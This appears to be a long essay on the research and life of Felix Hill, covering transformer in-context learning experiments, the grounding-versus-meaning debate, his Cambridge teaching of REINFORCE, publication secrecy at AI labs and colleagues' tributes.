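GPT-3's in-context learning must have come from its training text, the transformer design or both. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues, with Hill as senior author, replaced text with artificial data whose statistics they could control.

Chan and colleagues used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could either copy the label from the context or use the label it had learned from earlier sequences. The researchers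 called the second strategy in-weights learning.

Two tests distinguished the strategies. In one, the network saw two characters that were absent from its training, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so it could learn the labels only from the context. In the other, the ninth character had appeared in training but not in the context, so the network had to recall its label from memory.

Networks trained on more bursty sequences were better at learning from context but worse at remembering. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Networks also relied more on context when a character could have several labels or when its drawings varied more. The last result surprised the team because variation makes the task harder, but it evidently hindered remembering more than learning from context.

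Language has these properties. A rare name may be missing from thousands of pages and then appear ten times on one, and many words change meaning with context. But language models also remember a great deal, while the networks in these experiments did one or the other. The team got both by making some characters much more common than others, according to Zipf's law:

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

Here x is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, and α sets the skew. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the networks learned only from context. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first, and a single network both remembered the ten most common characters and learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1. The team noted that the best value may depend on the training set-up, so the match could be partly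 luck.

The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never did better than guessing on the context test, no matter how the team adjusted the training. Yet an LSTM agent in Hill's simulated rooms had earlier learned new names better than chance when its training directly rewarded that skill. So recurrent networks can acquire some in-context learning, but these experiments suggest they don't develop it when they can also succeed by remembering training examples.

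### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended training to up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked and then gradually disappeared. The network kept improving at its training task throughout, so a developer watching only that score wouldn't have noticed the loss. Deeper networks also lost the ability, as did networks trained on word embeddings from Meta's LLaMA language models instead of images.

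The most reliable remedy was a penalty on large weights. It stopped the decline for as long as the team trained the networks, but left them with little or no in-weights learning. A moderate Zipf skew delayed the decline, which may be why nobody had reported it in large language models. The team lacked the computing resources to test models of that size.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, again including Hill, traced the change inside a two-layer transformer. The strategy that took over was a hybrid in which the network stored each character's label in its weights but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. The team showed this by swapping the two labels in the context. Early in training the network produced the swapped labels, and later it produced the ones stored in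 its weights.

In both strategies, the second layer finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. Initially, the first layer attaches each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can look for the label of a matching image. Later, the first layer stops doing this, and the second layer looks directly for the remembered label. The strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second.

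The sharing helps in-context learning to appear at all. A new network trained on data that required in-context learning learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the team gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training using the hybrid strategy. *Coopetition* is a term from game theory for rivals who also cooperate.

The team put the idea into a small mathematical model, in which training minimises

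L = (C + μ)·H + α·‖a‖²·‖d‖²

C is the error of the in-context strategy and H is the error of the hybrid. Only the in-context strategy uses the numbers in a, and only the hybrid uses those in d, but both errors also depend on shared numbers. The last term, where α is now the strength of the competition, raises L when both strategies are kept. If μ is above 0, L can reach 0 only when the hybrid makes no errors and a has shrunk to 0. Because d is larger and slower to learn, the in-context strategy appears first and then disappears.

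The model predicts that the faster strategy will persist if μ is 0. In the real network, in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of a character. When the team removed this disadvantage by putting the same drawing in the context, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old results, because the team derived the change from the model before testing it. The data were sequences of images and labels, so how much of this happens in a language model remains open.

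### Does meaning need a link to the world?

Hill had suspected since SimLex-999 that text alone might not be enough to learn what words mean. At a 2020 workshop on language in reinforcement learning, he asked whether models like BERT could ever really understand language. The clear difference from people, he said, was that BERT doesn't learn to connect words to actions or perception. He proposed agents as an alternative, and reported that when an agent had learned to predict what it would observe several steps ahead, its internal states held more of the kind of knowledge that language can express. BERT also learns by prediction, and Hill called this important common ground. He also combined the two approaches by using BERT's embeddings in an agent trained on formulaic instructions. The agent could then follow instructions that people had worded freely.

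In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019, published in a journal in 2020), McClelland, Hill and colleagues developed the case for grounding. If we read that John spread jam on bread, and then that the knife had been in poison, we realise that the bread is now dangerous, though neither sentence mentions it. We could learn the same from a silent film. They argued that we therefore understand a situation, and that words are only one source of clues to it. Language models learn from words alone. They also lose whatever falls outside their limited input, as a patient with damage to the brain's fast-learning memory system would. The team sketched a system that would combine words, objects and context with a lasting memory, and later add actions. They thought that understanding abstract language should build on understanding concrete situations.

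The best-known argument against text-only models is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Bender and Koller distinguished form, the words themselves, from meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages until it can imitate them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out, however well it used the word. They argued that a model trained only on form would have the same limitation, and that more text wouldn't remove it.

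Hill and the psychologist Steven Piantadosi rejected this conclusion in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022). They began by arguing against the assumption that reference, the link from a word to things in the world, determines meaning. *Justice* doesn't refer to an object we can point at, and a perpetual motion machine can't exist, but we understand both terms. Even *postage stamp* isn't tied to its usual referents, because we would recognise a stamp made of glass or one that exists only online. Something is a stamp because of its connection to paying, letters and delivery.

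In "Meaning without reference in large language models", Steven Piantadosi and Hill concluded that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. For example, the physics equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and most people who use it know little about what the terms ultimately refer to. On this view, whether a system has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to each other, so it can't be determined from the system's training data or design.

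Piantadosi and Hill then argued that text could reveal the right relations. Human concepts shape what people write, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cited evidence that text-trained models recover much of the structure of colour space, and that a few grounded examples are enough to match a model's relations to real colours.

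Piantadosi and Hill conceded that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of *coconut*, including what one looks like, and that perception and action may lead to the richest understanding. They described reference as one "optional" aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts but not others.

Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that a single term can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole vocabulary can, since people who understand *perpetual motion machine* have seen machines and motion. Their reply is also weaker on intentions, which are central to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill thought it "probable" that language models do some implicit planning, but this was a conjecture about the models' internal workings.

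Hill's last statement on the subject, *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024), moved from whether language models have meanings to what their success implies about language. He proposed that a word's embedding is like a prototype, the typical case people have in mind (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). Each layer of the transformer then adjusts the embedding to the context. In *They sneezed the foam off the cappuccino*, for example, the pattern of the whole sentence gives *sneezed* a meaning it doesn't normally have. Linguists call such patterns constructions, and Hill thought that transformers learn something very similar. He therefore saw the success of transformers as circumstantial evidence for views that some linguists and psychologists had long held.

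He also withdrew his old slogan, writing that people do have strong expectations about how words fit together and that "syntax is a thing". In 2015 he had objected to deriving syntax from the intuitions of a few trained linguists instead of from language in use. The essay contains no new experiments, and a network that can learn almost any pattern is weak evidence for one theory of patterns over another.

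Hill's position changed most between 2020 and 2022. In his 2020 paper with McClelland, he treated grounded understanding of concrete situations as the foundation for the rest. By 2022 he thought the foundation was relations between concepts, many of which models could learn from text, and that perception enriched a meaning that was already there. He still believed that experience of the world would improve language models, and in 2024 he thought they might need much more grounding to stop stating falsehoods with confidence. He also continued to treat prediction and context as the source of meaning, as he had since his student days.

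Researchers remain divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The book also describes a defence of language models that keeps reference as part of meaning. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name, and a language model may inherit reference from that community too. If so, Piantadosi and Hill didn't need to treat reference as optional.

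*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct objection to the idea that a model can have meaning by reproducing the relations between human concepts. It argues that the human relations rest on bodily experience and social practice, while the model's copy doesn't. That difference is real, but it takes a further argument to show that it removes meaning altogether. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) sets out several kinds of grounding, including one that consists of relations between internal representations and another that depends on the senses and movement. A text-only model could have the first without the second. Experiments can measure how closely the model's relations match those of people, but they can't determine whether relations learned only from text count as meaning.

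## Teaching, writing about research, and colleagues' tributes

Hill's interest in how words get their meaning also shaped his teaching. In 2018 he and Stephen Clark, a DeepMind colleague, taught a course on neural networks for language to master's students at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, where Hill had taken his doctorate. The course page, Hill's *Deep Learning for Language Processing*, lists 15 lectures. Hill gave six, on word embeddings, recurrent networks, the LSTM, convolutional networks (which apply the same weights to each short stretch of the input), sentence representations and, finally, agents that learn language by acting. Clark gave five, and the guest lecturers Ed Grefenstette and Chris Dyer gave two each. The course also covered the "sometimes overlooked" question of why neural networks suit language.

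For the practical exercise, students trained their own versions of Hill's dictionary system, which finds a word from its definition. The page links to the code and data. Hill warned that the data differed slightly from the original paper's, so the scores weren't directly comparable.

### The closing lecture at Cambridge

Hill's slides for the last lecture, *Situated Language Learning with Policy Gradients*, begin with the question "don't you think this bedroom is a bit of a pigsty?" The listener has to work out that this is a request to tidy up. Hill then turned to the much more basic problem of how an agent can learn from rewards at all.

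Training a neural network normally depends on the gradient, a list of numbers that tells how much the score would change if each weight changed slightly. The weights then move in the direction that improves the score. But an agent's reward comes from its environment, and the agent has no formula for the environment. Hill took the students through the standard solution line by line. Call everything that happens in one episode a trajectory, τ. Let R(τ) be its total reward and P(τ) the probability that the agent follows it, given its current weights. The agent should maximise its average reward:

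J = Σ P(τ)·R(τ)

The sum runs over all possible trajectories. Only P depends on the weights, so the gradient, written ∇, applies only to P:

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ)·R(τ)

The next step is to multiply each term by P(τ)/P(τ), which equals 1. Since ∇P/P is the same as ∇log P, this gives

∇J = Σ P(τ)·R(τ)·∇log P(τ)

The result is again an average over trajectories, so the agent can estimate it by acting many times and averaging the results. The agent also doesn't need a formula for the environment. P(τ) is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The environment's part doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero. That leaves only the agent's action probabilities, which the network can compute.

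The method built on this formula is called REINFORCE. In Hill's example, an agent goes up (probability 0.64), then right (0.47), then picks something up (0.92), and gets a reward of 1 only at the end. Because the total reward is 1, the update raises the probability of all three actions, whether or not the first two helped. Hill compared this with supervised learning, in which the network is given the right answer each time and can be corrected when it does badly. The agent gets only a reward, which doesn't show what it should have done after a bad result, or whether something else would have been better after a good one.

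Hill put the obvious objections to his own research on the slides. Under the heading "Isn't learning slow?" he wrote "500,000!!!!!" across a training curve, then showed that an agent learned new words faster if it already knew 20 others than if it knew two. He ended by asking which aspects of language the approach didn't cover. Hinting, as in the bedroom remark, is a good candidate, because an agent rewarded for finding a pink ladder gets no practice at working out what a speaker is implying.

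Two years later, Hill gave the lecture on language in the series by DeepMind and University College London, using the examples of the beetle and the pet fish.

### Khipu

Hill also helped organise Khipu 2023, an AI summer school in Montevideo, Uruguay. He invited Cho to speak, and Cho remembers how excited Hill was about the football match they would see and their trip to Buenos Aires.

The first Khipu, in 2019, was a response to Latin America's small part in AI research. According to the organisers' report, Khipu (2021), the region had 12% of the world's population but produced only about 3% of the field's peer-reviewed publications. Researchers there also said they didn't know one another. In 2019, 1,030 people applied and 203 got places, and every accepted student who asked for a travel grant received one. Google gave participants free use of its AI chips, which some used to train BETO,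 a Spanish version of BERT. Khipu's 2023 call for applications again offered free registration and help with travel, and didn't require applicants to submit a paper.

### "200Bn Weights of Responsibility"

In October 2024 Hill published *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, an essay about working in AI research. He called the work fulfilling, but argued that the way the field had grown put a strain on the people in it, and that they should talk about this openly.

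One source of strain was the rivalry between a few very large companies, which Hill compared to a war. Elisa G. de Lope, a machine learning researcher who had read some of his papers during her doctorate, writes in *On the weight of AI* that the drive to be first struck her too when she moved from a university to an industrial laboratory. *Burning out*, an Interconnects post about AI laboratories in general, calls the war comparison out of touch while real wars are going on. It compares the work instead to training with a team of elite athletes, since in both the margins are fine and people only find out how well they prepared when they meet the competition.

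Hill also thought it weighed on researchers that a small change to a model could move a company's share price. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) puts seven companies, including Google and Meta, at over 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A 3% fall in all seven would therefore take about 1% off the index. These figures make the worry understandable, though they don't show that any small change to a model has moved a share price.

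His argument about cost matters more for science. To find out whether an idea improves a model, a researcher would ideally train the model several times with the idea and several times without it, because results vary between runs. Hill pointed out that even the largest companies can't afford to keep retraining their largest models. His own studies of in-context learning relied on training many small transformers, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the tests on a large language model. Small experiments are still worth doing, but their results need to be checked at full size, which by Hill's account hardly anybody can do.

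Finally, he noted that researchers had long built their careers on published papers, but minor improvements to a language model had become trade secrets, so people in companies could no longer be sure their work would be published. He thought academics should go on publishing.

### What the companies still publish

Later reporting mostly supports Hill on publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former scientists at the company told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade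 several staff members that a paper should be published. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and much of Hill's later work relied on it.

The new rules also made it harder to publish studies that might expose weaknesses in products, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. This goes further than Hill's point about trade secrets, because a paper on a product's faults may contain nothing useful to a competitor. DeepMind said at the time that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company.

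Its rivals have become more secretive too. In 2021 Hill and his co-authors could still publish the size of the language model inside Frozen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, dataset size, training time or training code for several of their most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which checks companies against 100 indicators of openness, lowered OpenAI's score from 49 to 35 in a year. Even AI21 Labs, a high scorer, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, all of which it had disclosed in 2024.

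The companies still publish research, though. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from leading companies and universities. The companies' safety and reliability research increasingly focused on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and testing before release. Google DeepMind's report on SIMA 2 even included the agent's weaker scores in mathematics and science.

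Commercial secrecy about language models probably isn't the only reason for the change. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined, so the decline may have begun at some of the conferences before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The papers companies still published documented their methods better than before. The study suggests this may be because the remaining papers are essentially academic research.

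It is harder to tell how much researchers mind. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported by Nolan. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two for each departure. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, observed that the fall coincided with the stricter rules, but current and former staff also mentioned low morale, competing offers of cash, and shares in companies about to go public. Of the people who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies keep the same training details private, so freedom to publish is unlikely to have been the main attraction for them. It may have mattered more to those who left to start their own companies.

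Hill claimed that publication had become uncertain, which is about right for the methods behind the strongest models. Small experiments on how networks learn, like most of his own, reveal much less. Universities can also afford them, so his advice to academics is more practical than it might sound.

### Colleagues' tributes

Hill died in December 2024, although some profiles give January 2025, when the news spread.

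Cho wrote his tribute on 9 December and posted it on 31 December. He describes Hill as extremely confident in his opinions, and says a conversation with him could be deeply philosophical and still light-hearted. They were close friends from the day Hill told him that syntax isn't a thing, and Hill also introduced him to another of his best friends. They joked about their enormous tables for years. In early 2018 Hill looked through the papers from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and told Cho that several had "The Really Enormous Table" and that the two of them had only themselves to blame. "Even in serious research, we could not stop having fun together," Cho wrote.

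In another tribute, a researcher whom Hill had mentored compiled an unsigned list of his talks and essays, and called him generous and thoughtful, with an irreverent wit. The most practical item is a guide to writing a paper. Hill taught this researcher to write the story of a project at the start, with imagined results, and to let the story guide the choice of experiments. Each new set of results might then change the story. Someone who has written down the result they want could easily become attached to it, so the method only works if they are willing to rewrite. Hill seems to have been willing, since his papers report surprises such as the success of the bag of words.

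The list also recommends a talk on what deep learning can teach us about linguistics. The talk opens with an entertaining attack on the tradition of Noam Chomsky, who held that people are born with much of their grammar. In another talk, Hill explains why transformers suit language, an explanation the compiler thought was badly underappreciated.

The list also includes "The bittersweet lesson", an essay from late 2024. Its title plays on "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use increasing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Hill had often worked in that spirit, using ordinary neural networks without special parts for grammar or symbols. He had asked the compiler for comments on a draft.
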